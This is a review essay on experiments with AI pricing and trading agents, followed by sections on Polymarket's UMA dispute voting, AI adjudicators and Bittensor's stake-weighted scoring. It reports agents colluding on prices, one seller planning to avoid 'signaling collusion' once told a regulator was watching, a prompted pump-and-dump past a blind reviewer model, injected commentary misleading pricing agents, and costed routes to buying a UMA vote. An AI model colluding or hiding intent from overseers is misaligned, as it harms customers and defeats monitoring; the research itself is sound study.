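A language model already has general knowledge of business, so it might start colluding within a few rounds. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five AI buyers and five AI sellers trade lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the sellers $80 and was worth $100 to the buyers. Whenever a bid met or exceeded an asking price, the buyer and seller traded at the average of the two prices. The researchers prompted the agents to earn as much as possible for their companies and did not mention cooperation. In ten sessions the sellers could message each other once per round, and in another ten they couldn't.

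The sellers, all running on GPT-4.1, used the messages to discuss prices. Their asking prices drew closer together and stayed above $90, the midpoint that the researchers treated as the competitive price. But buyers often refused these prices. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at $451 against $613, though that difference is uncertain too. Dividing total profit by the average profit per sale gives an estimate of 43 sales with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150 in each case.

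The $90 benchmark is also somewhat arbitrary. With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, everyone can trade at any price between $80 and $100, so $91 is not clearly collusive. The experiment is better evidence that the sellers tried to collude than that they succeeded.

Pressure from management affected prices more than the sellers' messages did. In some sessions the sellers' prompt included a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission any agent that failed to keep healthy profit margins, and the average price rose to $96.26. On its own, a warning that a regulator was monitoring the sellers' messages lowered the average to $86.24, but with both the note and the warning it was $96.16. However, the note also told the sellers that management was tracking their average sale price, which gave them a reason to hold out for a high price even without help from competitors.

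### Testing whether anyone enforces the high price

A seller may charge a high price because it is bad at pricing. To distinguish this from collusion, Tran and Yu saved a simulated market partway through and ran two copies from that point with the same random draws. In one copy, they forced an agent to cut its price by 10 percent for one period. Any difference in the rival's later prices was a response to the cut. Even a rival that maximizes only current profit will lower its price by roughly a third of the cut, so they counted only a larger response as punishment. They also required the cut to be unprofitable.

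Of nine AI models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished the 10 percent price cut, which it matched in full. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. None of the models that traded securities punished unless the prompt told them to.

Much of what looked like collusion came from the models following crude rules. The researchers multiplied all the money amounts by ten, as if changing the currency. A competent seller would have multiplied its price by ten as well, keeping the same relative margin, but most of the models didn't, apparently because they anchored on particular numbers. The researchers also tested a kind of evidence that Sara Fish and colleagues had used in earlier work on GPT-4, the tendency of a firm's price to follow its rival's previous price. An agent that cared only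 about the current period produced the same pattern, although it had no reason to punish its rival.

The agents' written reasoning was also a poor predictor of their behavior. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. In the trading market, agents running on the small model Qwen3-8B could message each other. About 80 percent of their messages proposed acting together, but none of the agents responded when another stopped cooperating.

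Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different rivals. They then paired it with a copy of itself, as might happen if two competing firms bought the same product:

| Rival during training | Price when two copies meet | Response to a 10% cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Close to competitive | None | No cartel to enforce |
| A rival that copies its last price | About twice cost | None | Cheating pays |
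| A rival that often undercuts | About twice cost in most runs | Usually matches the cut | Cheating loses money in 4 of 9 runs |

When the last two kinds of pair settled at twice cost, they earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. An observer who saw only prices and profits could not tell them apart, but a newcomer would do well by undercutting one kind and might not by undercutting the other. The pairs that enforced their price did so weakly, since price cuts of 5 percent or less were still profitable. None of the language models discovered a real price war without help, because they hardly ever tried one during training. A price war would have deterred the undercutting rival and earned them more.

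### Published rules with fines

A regulator that can't copy a market and force someone to cheat can instead watch public data and fine firms that appear to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) tests this approach in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two AI firms could each make two products, and each could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. Earlier work had found that AI firms in this position often divide the market, each taking over one product.

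The researchers scored market division from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe), based on how much the firms specialized and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with the Nash equilibrium. One group of firms had no rules, and another had a written ban on collusion in its prompts. In a third group, a simple program monitored output and applied published penalties, starting with a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension.

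| Average over 90 runs | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market division score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models. The written ban had mixed effects, lowering the average score for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. The results fit the earlier rule that cheating is profitable only when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Publishing the penalties was not enough to make the firms comply. The program still issued 427 fines and acted in 81 of the 90 runs.

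The fines depended on largely the same measures as the final score, so the experiment shows only that the firms did less of what the program could detect. Customers may have gained less than the score suggests, and the fines themselves may account for part of the fall in profit. The experiment also did not test whether the firms would have punished each other, so some of the division may have been habit rather than an enforced arrangement.

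### Price wars and bankruptcies

Some AI sellers charge too little to survive. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) describes a simulated market called "The Crash", in which five AI firms buy a product for $1 a unit and sell it over 365 days. About 30 customers arrive each day, and each buys from the cheapest of three randomly chosen firms. Each firm starts with $500, pays $2 a day in overhead and leaves the market for good if its cash falls below zero.

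The researchers ran the market three times with each of three models. Of the 15 firms running on Gemini 3 Flash, 13 went bankrupt after undercutting each other until prices fell below cost. Ten of the 15 firms running on GPT 5.4 also went bankrupt. None of the firms running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and they settled on a stable price of 1.94 times cost. In the markets that crashed, the surviving firms had little competition left and raised their prices to about 3.4 times cost with Gemini and 3.7 times with GPT.

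The crashes got worse when customers compared prices at more firms. When customers compared all five, more than 65 percent of firms failed with every model, even when all five were told to price above cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. This is probably because customers who see every price all buy from the cheapest firm, while the others still pay overhead and may be left with unsold stock.

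The setup probably exaggerates the danger. According to the paper's profit formula, firms lose 5 percent of their cash to a tax every day, which would halve an idle reserve in two weeks. Real firms can save for a price war, borrow, or close for a while and reopen. Three runs per model are also too few to rank the models reliably.

It is also unclear whether the stable Claude firms were colluding, because nobody forced one of them to cut its price. As a proposed remedy, the researchers trained a small model to keep its price steady at around $2. After the training, 68 percent of its untrained competitors survived, compared with none before. This prevents a crash, but customers still pay twice what the product costs, and a competition authority might find it hard to tell such a market from a cartel.

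### Manipulation through messages

In a pump-and-dump, someone buys an asset cheaply, promotes it so that others buy, and sells to them at the higher price. Each step can look ordinary on its own. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated an exchange where ten agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could trade, launch their own tokens and send public or private messages. In four of the eight runs, another language model reviewed every financial request and could allow it, flag it as suspicious or block it. Flagging did not stop a request, and the reviewer could not flag or block messages.

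One run included this sequence, involving a token called MOON:

| Round | Event | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GoldenWhale creates MOON, keeps 35 million tokens and privately asks CryptoGuru to build enthusiasm | Flagged |
| 2 | CryptoGuru buys MOON, publicly predicts a three- to fivefold rise and privately plans to sell in round 5 | Flagged |
| 2 | HappyTrader buys MOON, citing CryptoGuru's analysis | Allowed |
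| 3 | GoldenWhale and CryptoGuru try to sell | Blocked |
| 3 | HappyTrader sells half its tokens | Flagged |
| 49–52 | GoldenWhale tries to sell four more times | Blocked |
| 53 | GoldenWhale tries again, and its balance drops to zero | Flagged |

The reviewer judged one agent's requests at a time and saw some of that agent's earlier messages but none from other agents, so it could not connect GoldenWhale's tokens with CryptoGuru's promotion. Across the four runs, it blocked 46 percent of the requests it classed as pump-and-dump but only 11 percent of those it classed as coordinated manipulation. The same reviewer assigned both the class and the decision, and nobody checked the classes independently, so these percentages are not detection rates.

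The experiment provides little evidence about whether agents manipulate markets on their own initiative, because the prompt told GoldenWhale to launch a token, recruit the promoter, attract ordinary traders and plan an exit. It even gave MOON as an example name. The agents chose only the wording, timing and individual trades. There is also no clear victim. HappyTrader's cash fell from about $9,000 to $5,000 when it bought and was back above $9,000 after it had sold half. David Byrd's *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025) is more relevant to unprompted manipulation. As Li and colleagues summarize it, a trading agent trained by reinforcement learning can use a language model to influence the traders it deals with.

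False or slanted information can also steer the agents that set prices. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) changed the market information that one pricing agent received, without giving it any instructions. In some tests they changed only how the figures looked. In others they added a sentence of unfounded market commentary, though demand in the simulation never changed. Pessimistic commentary had some of the largest effects. It turned the model Gemma-9B's average profit, equivalent to about $205 a day in the two-shop example, into a loss of about $220.

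The effect spread to firms with unaltered information because they responded to the misled agent's prices. Among the twelve models tested, larger ones were not consistently harder to mislead. The $220 loss is an average over both firms, so a rival who planted the commentary could easily have lost money too. The study shows how to disrupt a competitor more clearly than how to profit from doing so.

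Removing the commentary before it reached the agent eliminated its effect. This does no harm in a simulation where commentary is always worthless, but a real shop would also lose real news about demand. A simple filter can't tell real news from fake, whereas Polymarket's traders mostly did in the market on Bitcoin's inventor.

### When nobody intended to collude

Competition law mainly concerns agreements. According to Dou and colleagues, enforcers of the main US statute, the Sherman Act, look for communication between competitors or evidence of shared intent. Liability for market manipulation often depends on whether someone meant to mislead others. Both approaches rely on the assumption that a person made a plan, which was not true in several of these experiments.

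Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair point about ordinary language, but Dou and colleagues use the word for an outcome in which traders earn more than they would under competition and each could gain for one period, at the others' expense, by deviating. Whatever it is called, this outcome makes prices less accurate and costs other traders money.

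The law fits some of the experiments better than others. The metal sellers exchanged messages about prices that would look like ordinary price-fixing if people had sent them. GoldenWhale's prompt contained the whole scheme, so a court could find the intent in the principal's own instructions. The Q-learning shops are a harder case because they punish each other without communicating, and their owners asked only for profit. The traders with the shared learning error don't respond to each other, so there is no arrangement for a court to break up. A better learning method would help, but a law against agreements gives nobody a reason to adopt one.

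Tran and Yu's results suggest caution in treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of intent, since most of the agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. An agent might also choose its words with an observer in mind. After learning that a regulator was watching, one of the metal sellers planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

A regulator could act on outcomes regardless of intent, as with the fines in the Cournot experiment, but it would risk punishing firms that set high prices independently or by mistake. Forcing one agent to cheat gives better evidence, but the regulator would need copies of the agents and a realistic copy of their market. Few firms are likely to hand these over unless the law requires it.

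### From simulations to live markets

Most of these markets have between two and ten agents and one or two goods. High prices in a real market attract new competitors, but none of the pricing experiments lets new firms enter. Dou and colleagues found that collusion weakens as the number of traders grows, so results from two-firm markets probably overstate the risk in crowded ones. Changing a market's rules might also alter the results as much as changing the model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment in which traders who bid at random, but could not make a loss, achieved nearly as much of the possible gain from trade as people did.

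The results are also uncertain because each experiment used only a few fixed prompt wordings, and Tran and Yu found that the wording affected how heavily agents traded. The experiments also left out the employees who would normally notice a strange price, and none used the strongest models now available. These omissions could make collusion look either more or less likely than it is. Tran and Yu warn against taking their mostly negative results as evidence that deployed trading systems are safe.

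Real sellers have used automated pricing for years. Research cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that it was widespread on Amazon's marketplace a decade ago. According to Dou and colleagues, US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. The best-known field evidence on collusion is a study of German gas stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024). Profit margins rose after stations appeared to adopt pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. Where a station had one or two rivals, margins rose only if the station and all its rivals had adopted the software.

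This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since a program that only judged demand better should also have helped stations with no competitors. But the researchers inferred from price movements which stations used the software, and they could not see how it worked, so its effect may have come from learned punishment, a shared error or something else. The software also predates today's language models, and there is no comparable field study of AI agents that run on them.

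## Token holders who settle Polymarket disputes

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts settle on a price feed, but for most of its questions somebody has to read the news and decide what happened. In the early years, Polymarket's staff settled disputes. Since 2022, disputes have gone to UMA, an oracle service whose token holders vote on the answer. Any holder can vote, including one who has bet on the outcome.

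### From proposal to payout

When an event appears to be over, someone proposes an answer and locks up a bond, typically $750, according to *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Other people then have between two hours and two days to challenge the answer by locking up an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer earns a reward.

The first challenge resets the question, and someone can propose an answer again (Nechepurenko, 2026, *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*). The new proposal typically arrives in less than an hour. Only a second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders for a vote.

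Few Polymarket questions reach a token-holder vote. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1 percent, and Polymarket says 0.21 percent of its markets reached a vote in the year to May 2026. But the disputed contracts include some of the largest. Bloomberg counted 230 contracts that went through the dispute process in April 2026 alone, with more than $1 billion in combined trading.

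Holders must stake their tokens to vote. UMA's older documentation describes two 24-hour stages. In the first, voters submit an encoded vote that nobody else can read, and they can replace it until the stage closes. In the second, they reveal it. Under UMA's current rules, holders must vote with at least 5 million tokens in total, and the holders of 65 percent of staked tokens must agree. If either condition isn't met, the vote rolls over into another round, and after several failed rounds the question is dropped unresolved.

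Voters can also answer that it is too early to say. More than half of the 3,323 past votes that Liu and colleagues collected ended with that answer, so many disputes arise only because a proposer submitted an outcome too early.

UMA takes staked tokens from people who vote for a losing answer or fail to vote, and gives those tokens to people who vote for the winning answer. Stakers also receive newly issued tokens.

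### Voting with the expected majority

UMA's software can't check an answer against the event, so it treats the winning answer as correct and penalizes everyone who voted for a different one. This rewards voters for predicting how others will vote.

Suppose a voter gains $10 if her side wins and loses $10 if it loses. She is certain that the right answer is "no" but thinks "yes" has a 70 percent chance of winning. Voting "yes" earns her $4 on average (0.7 × $10 − 0.3 × $10), and voting "no" loses her $4. Her own opinion affects this calculation only as evidence of how others will vote.

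Rahman and colleagues compare this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges win by choosing the contestant they expect the other judges to choose. Voting this way still often produces the true answer. If the question is who won a football match, every voter can look up the score and knows that the others can too, so the true answer is the obvious one for strangers to agree on. Game theorists call such an answer a Schelling point.

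Voters can rely less on the truth when the rules have two plausible readings or the evidence is unavailable. One Polymarket contract depended on whether an American strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear site, but the two governments disagreed and no neutral party could visit. In such cases, voters need something else to agree on, such as an earlier ruling, a note from Polymarket or the known opinion of a large holder.

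UMA keeps votes secret so that voters won't copy each other, but they argue about disputes on the chat platform Discord and can announce their votes there. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an investigation for Barron's, describes a $12 million contract on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. A voter with about 10 percent of the vote announced a "yes", and the price of "yes" rose as high as 96.5 cents without any fresh news. Polymarket then stated that credible reports had not confirmed a conversation. Dozens of voters switched, and the contract settled as "no".

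A rollover gives voters another way to learn what others think, because the revealed votes from the failed round are public. UMA raised the agreement threshold to 65 percent so that votes with weak majorities would roll over and voters would have time to reconsider. Some will reconsider the evidence, but others may just join the side that is ahead.

### The cost of buying a ruling

Slashing does not deter someone who expects to control the vote, because only the losers pay. UMA relies on a different penalty for this case. If holders of 65 percent of the stake voted against reality, it argues, the token would lose much of its value within a week, and so would the attackers' holdings. The attack pays if the winnings on Polymarket exceed this loss:

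loss on tokens = number of tokens × (average price paid − average price when sold)

In May 2026 a token cost 51 cents and all tokens together were worth about $46 million, so there were roughly 90 million of them. Far fewer take part in votes. Figures for the vote on Strategy's Bitcoin sale, described below, imply that voters used about 20 million tokens. An attacker could buy 65 percent of these from the people who now vote with them, or could bring in enough other tokens to outvote everyone:

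| Route to 65 percent | Tokens needed | Cost at 51 cents | Loss if the price then halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from existing voters | 13 million | $6.6 million | $3.3 million |
| Outvote existing voters | 37 million | $18.9 million | $9.5 million |

Both routes would cost more in practice, because buying so many tokens would drive up the price. The second would require buying about half of all the tokens not currently used to vote.

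The possible winnings are harder to estimate. Trading volume is a poor guide because the same share can change hands many times. An attacker gains only on shares that other people will sell cheaply. Suppose he buys 5 million "yes" shares at an average of 10 cents and then forces a false "yes". He makes $4.5 million on the shares and loses $3.3 million on tokens, for a net profit of $1.2 million. Few contracts are big enough for this, but he can use the same tokens to vote on several contracts at once.

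Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for 3,029 disputed markets. They measured an attacker's possible gain by open interest, the total value of positions not yet settled. In 24 markets, open interest was greater than the value of 65 percent of the voters' stake. Open interest overstates the gain, because one attacker could rarely capture all of it. But the comparison also treats the attacker's whole stake as lost, although the tokens would still be worth something.

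UMA's designers wanted the token to become more valuable as more money depended on it. UMA's older documentation says the system may charge fees and use them to buy tokens, so that a controlling share would cost more than an attack could earn. Since then Polymarket has grown much larger, while the token's price has fallen 98 percent from its peak in February 2021.

The calculation changes for someone who already holds tokens and has a bet. Suppose a voter has 2 million tokens, a tenth of the votes cast, and 300,000 "yes" shares. Her vote raises the "yes" share from 58 to 68 percent, enough for her to collect $300,000 instead of nothing.

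If the bad ruling lowers the token's price by 5 percent, her tokens lose $51,000. Token holders as a group lose $2.3 million, but other people bear nearly all of that loss. If "yes" loses despite her vote and slashing takes, say, a thousandth of her stake, she loses about $1,000. She only needs to be on one side of a divided vote, not to buy a majority. Where the wording is ambiguous, the token's price may not fall at all, because many holders will consider the ruling reasonable.

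### The minerals contract

In March 2025 Polymarket ran a contract, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Public evidence showed that it had not yet agreed, but someone proposed "yes" as the outcome. Others challenged the proposal, and the token holders ruled for "yes".

A single actor used 25 percent of the voting power, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026). That is far below 65 percent, so many other voters must have chosen "yes" too. Rahman and colleagues suggest that smaller voters may be afraid to vote for the correct answer once a large holder has visibly backed the wrong one. Others may have had their own bets or misread the news, and no one can determine their reasons from the votes alone.

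Polymarket called the episode an "unprecedented" governance attack, according to the headline of a news report that Liu and colleagues cite. James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Wall Street Journal in 2026 that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He said the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money and wanted someone to blame. His explanation may be true of many complaints, but it's hard to reconcile with Polymarket's own description of the minerals vote.

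### Strategy's Bitcoin sale

The dispute over Strategy, a company that holds a large reserve of Bitcoin, was about what the contract's rules meant. Traders bet on whether Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026. On June 1 the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins, for about $2.5 million, between May 26 and May 31.

Traders who saw the filing pushed "yes" from 10 cents to about 80, according to the digital-asset firm Galaxy (2026). One of them bought around 700,000 shares at 76 cents each. Polymarket then added a note to the contract: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of "yes" dropped below one cent within seconds. After "no" was proposed and challenged twice, the question went to a vote, and "no" won with 98.6 percent, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*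 (2026).

Supporters of the ruling argued that a contract ending on May 31 can't settle on information that nobody had until June. Galaxy replied that the rules asked whether Strategy "sells" Bitcoin by the deadline, named the company's own information as a source, and did not require an announcement by then. Galaxy owned "yes" shares, so it was not neutral, but its reading of the original wording is the more natural one. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth can be manipulated.

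Large holders did not decide this dispute. The four biggest "no" voters had nearly 7 million votes between them, according to LeoDex's *Polymarket splits Strategy bitcoin contracts on May vs. June disclosure timing*. That was more than 25 times the entire "yes" side, but if about 20 million votes were cast in all, "no" would still have had around 98 percent without them.

Polymarket's note probably mattered much more. Galaxy says UMA's voters treat such notes as binding and have never overruled one, although Polymarket officially describes them as guidance. A voter who expects everyone else to follow the note will lose tokens by ignoring it, whatever she thinks the original rules meant. Spreading UMA's tokens among more people would not have removed that incentive.

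Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications by question creators in a set of about 185,000 questions. A clarification can fix a badly worded contract, but one issued after the relevant news also determines which traders get paid.

### Who holds the votes

Several analyses have found that a few wallets cast a large share of UMA's votes. Rahman and colleagues used figures from a public dashboard in a survey first posted in October 2025. The Wall Street Journal combined blockchain records with Polymarket data in an article that Mint republished as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. Bloomberg examined three years of votes from more than 6,400 addresses, according to BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*.

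| Analysis | Period | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | When the survey was written | Top 5 wallets: 45.6%; top 13: over 65% |
| Wall Street Journal | Year to May 2026 | Top 10 wallets: over 50% in most disputes |
| Bloomberg | Three years to spring 2026 | Top 9 wallets: about 50% |

The three agree well, given that they cover different periods. Thirteen wallets voting together could reach the 65 percent threshold. But one holder may own several wallets, and one wallet can also vote with many owners' tokens. UMA.rocks, a service that pools owners' tokens and lets a committee vote with them, accounted for 8 percent of votes in recent disputes.

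Conflicts of interest are harder to measure, because analysts have to link a voter's wallet to a Polymarket account. The Journal could do this for at least 60 percent of active voters. It found that in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet money on the result. Devor examined a random sample of 50 contracts settled by vote over four months and found voters with active bets in 36 of them, all of whom voted the way they had bet.

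The two analyses may have reached such different figures, one in five and 36 in 50, because they linked wallets differently or counted different things as disputes. Both can miss a voter who bets through an unconnected wallet, so the true figures could be higher.

An honest person would also vote the way they bet. Someone who reads the rules and concludes that the answer is "no" has good reason to buy "no" shares and then vote "no". A voter who uses the name Scout told the Journal that voters without bets spend at most five minutes on a dispute, while those with money at stake do proper research. UMA.rocks had removed him from its committee over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied.

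Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, gave Barron's a different defense, saying that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. If he is right, that is reassuring about those rulings, but a large voter could still have swayed others by announcing a position before the vote.

If the largest wallets are nearly always on the winning side, that proves little about whether they control the results. They would win that often if they did, since their votes make up much of the majority. They would also win that often if they voted carefully and the answer was usually clear, or if they were good at guessing how everyone else would vote. Slashing moves tokens toward wallets that often win, so both accurate voters and those who are good at predicting the majority gain larger holdings over time.

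Better evidence would come from questions whose answers later became indisputable. If the owners of large wallets voted wrongly more often when they held bets, and their mistakes favored those bets, honest research would be a poor explanation for their votes. An analyst could also check whether voters bought their shares before or after the dispute began. The minerals contract is the kind of case to look for, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

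### Borrowed votes

An attacker who could borrow the tokens would avoid most of these costs. An attacker did this in April 2022 to Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project whose users could vote to change its rules and move its funds. He submitted a proposal to transfer the project's money and waited a day, as the rules required. He then took out about $1 billion in flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower must repay them within the same blockchain transaction.

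In that one transaction, he used the borrowed money to get more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million. He had no lasting investment in the project, so he didn't care whether its tokens lost value.

A flash loan would not work against UMA, because voters have to stake their tokens and commit and reveal their votes on different days, long after the loan would have come due. Anyone who asks to unstake must also go through a waiting period, during which they can't vote with those tokens. Attackers therefore still hold their tokens while the market reacts to the ruling.

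An ordinary loan lasting several weeks would get around these rules. The lender would want collateral and interest, and might not have millions of tokens to lend. But a borrower who owes a fixed number of tokens doesn't lose money when the token's price falls, because the lender takes that loss. UMA's main deterrent depends on voters owning the tokens they vote with.

### Approved proposers and a second review

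UMA built a managed version of its oracle, which the security firm OpenZeppelin (2025) audited in August 2025. Polymarket can use it to let only approved addresses propose answers. This should reduce premature proposals, the most common reason for a dispute. It does not change who votes once a dispute begins, and an approved proposer can still have a bet on the outcome.

Liu and colleagues would keep the token vote but add a trusted reviewer. Anyone could post a bond to appeal a ruling. The reviewer could slash everyone who voted for a false answer and use their stake to compensate the traders who lost money, but would not reverse the payout. This would punish a dishonest majority, which UMA's present slashing does not do.

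Before each vote, the system would also check that enough stake was at risk:

required stake = possible gain from a false ruling ÷ 0.65

A contract with $1 million at stake would need about $1.54 million in committed tokens. Anyone who controlled 65 percent of them would then risk $1 million to gain $1 million. Voters would also be paid for their time. This reward came to $480 or less for 99 percent of the contracts that met the stake requirement, even when the researchers assumed that checking the answer was expensive.

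Their proof assumes that the reviewer is always right and that every question has a definite answer. Their method could have helped with the minerals contract. The researchers acknowledge that it can't settle disputes over what the rules mean, and they give the Strategy contract as an example.

Galaxy proposes that every contract state from the start whether the event or its confirmation must come before the deadline, and that Polymarket not change this after people have bet. These rules would have prevented the Strategy dispute. Galaxy also wants token holders to abstain from voting on disputes over markets they have bet on, but dishonest voters could evade this by betting through a second wallet, much as a Sybil attacker uses extra identities.

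Other exchanges settle contracts without token votes. Kalshi decides its own contracts under rules filed with a federal regulator, and Polymarket's separate American platform doesn't use UMA either. Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange, has the operators of its network settle contracts with automated news software, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Traders on these exchanges have to trust the operator or the software instead of anonymous token holders.

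### AI adjudicators

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five AI models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions that UMA had already settled. Each model could search the web and answered every question three times, and its majority answer counted as its ruling. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 89.6 percent of disputes, Qwen Max in 89.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88 percent. Two versions of GPT-4o agreed in 78 and 71 percent.

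These figures measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. If the minerals contract was among the questions, a model that correctly answered "no" would have lost a point. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but that may not have stopped a model from finding an article about the ruling.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three smaller models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, taking the exchange's own rulings as correct. Using the same search results, the best model was right 82.4 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by each model's confidence raised this only to 83.4 percent. When the models could see each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy fell to about 76 percent, because some models replaced correct answers with wrong ones that other models had given confidently.

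The vote helped so little because the models made many of the same mistakes, with error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. By the formula used earlier for copies of one model, three adjudicators whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Kota found that all three models gave the same answer with high confidence on 47 percent of the questions, and that 97.9 percent of those answers were right. A more promising approach is for an exchange to settle these questions automatically and send the rest to people. This would save work but probably wouldn't relieve UMA of many of its hardest cases. The models scored above 92 percent on sports but below 67 percent on cryptocurrency and company news, the two subjects of the Strategy contract. Newer and larger models may do considerably better.

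An AI adjudicator has no tokens or bets, and it can explain every ruling. But if one model settles every dispute, a mistake in how it reads deadlines could affect hundreds of contracts. Whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions also gains much of the power that large token holders have now.

Traders could also try to exploit the model. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96 percent of the disputes. That consistency is desirable in a judge, but it also makes the model's rulings easy to predict. A trader with access to the same model could get its ruling in advance, publish a misleading article, and check whether the ruling changed before placing a bet. Using several models would make this harder, but less so if they all used the same sources, as Kota's three did.

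## Stake and reward in the Bittensor network

Bittensor uses stake-weighted votes to judge the quality of AI work. This is a vaguer question than those UMA's token holders vote on, which usually have a definite answer. Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, each for one kind of work, such as generating text or predicting protein structures. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. The network creates new tokens, called TAO, and divides them according to the scores.

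In March 2026, Bittensor had 128 active subnets with up to 256 participants each, and all of its TAO tokens together were worth about $3.4 billion, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Miners receive 41 percent of a subnet's new tokens, validators another 41 percent and the subnet's owner 18 percent.

Bittensor's validators can overrate their own miners and present the scores as a difference of opinion, because there is no cryptographic proof that a generated paragraph is useful. A storage network, by contrast, can use such a proof to check that a computer still holds a file. *Yuma Consensus*, a page of Bittensor's documentation, describes the scoring rule that is supposed to prevent such overrating.

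### How stake decides which scores count

Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners. For each miner, the network finds the stake-weighted median, which is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake matched or exceeded. The network lowers any score above the median to the median. It then multiplies each score by the validator's stake, adds up the results for each miner and pays miners in proportion to their totals.

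Suppose a subnet has two miners and three validators. Miner 1 does good work and miner 2 does poor work. The owner of miner 2 also owns validator A, which holds 51 percent of the stake.

| | Miner 1 | Miner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score from A (51% of stake) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score from B (30%) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score from C (19%) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Stake-weighted median | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total after cutting high scores | 0.100 | 0.508 |
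| Share of miners' pay | 16% | 84% |

B and C both give Miner 1 a score of 0.9, but together they hold only 49 percent of the stake, so the network cuts their scores to 0.1. A's score for Miner 2 stands because A holds a majority. A simple average weighted by stake would have given Miner 2 only 51 percent of the pay, so the median gives a majority holder more power and a minority holder less. If A had 49 percent of the stake, the two miners' shares would be reversed.

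Validators earn more when they give high scores to miners who end up well paid. With Bittensor's default settings, A would eventually also collect 84 percent of the validators' pay, leaving 16 percent for B and C. Bittensor calls this penalty slashing, but in its formulas a validator loses rewards and keeps its deposit. As on UMA, the safest strategy is to predict the majority, and a validator can save work by copying other validators' scores.

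The rule works only if honest validators hold most of the stake, as Bittensor acknowledges, and a bare majority may not be enough. Its developers simulated networks of 512 participants in which the honest side held 60 percent of the stake. To keep that share, the honest side had to produce 60 percent of the useful work when validators gave similar scores, and 73 percent when their scores varied widely. When scores varied widely, a dishonest group with 40 percent of the stake could therefore grow into a majority by doing about 30 percent of the useful work.

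### How many wallets make a majority

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured the concentration of stake in all 64 subnets active at the time, using 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1 percent of wallets were enough for a 51 percent majority. Both work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they have a commercial interest in Bittensor's weaknesses, but they took their data from a service that others can also use.

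The 90 percent figure overstates how concentrated control is because it includes miners, whose stake has no effect on the scores. Many miners hold very little, which raises the top 1 percent's share. Among validators alone, the top 1 percent held 64.5 percent of the stake in the average subnet.

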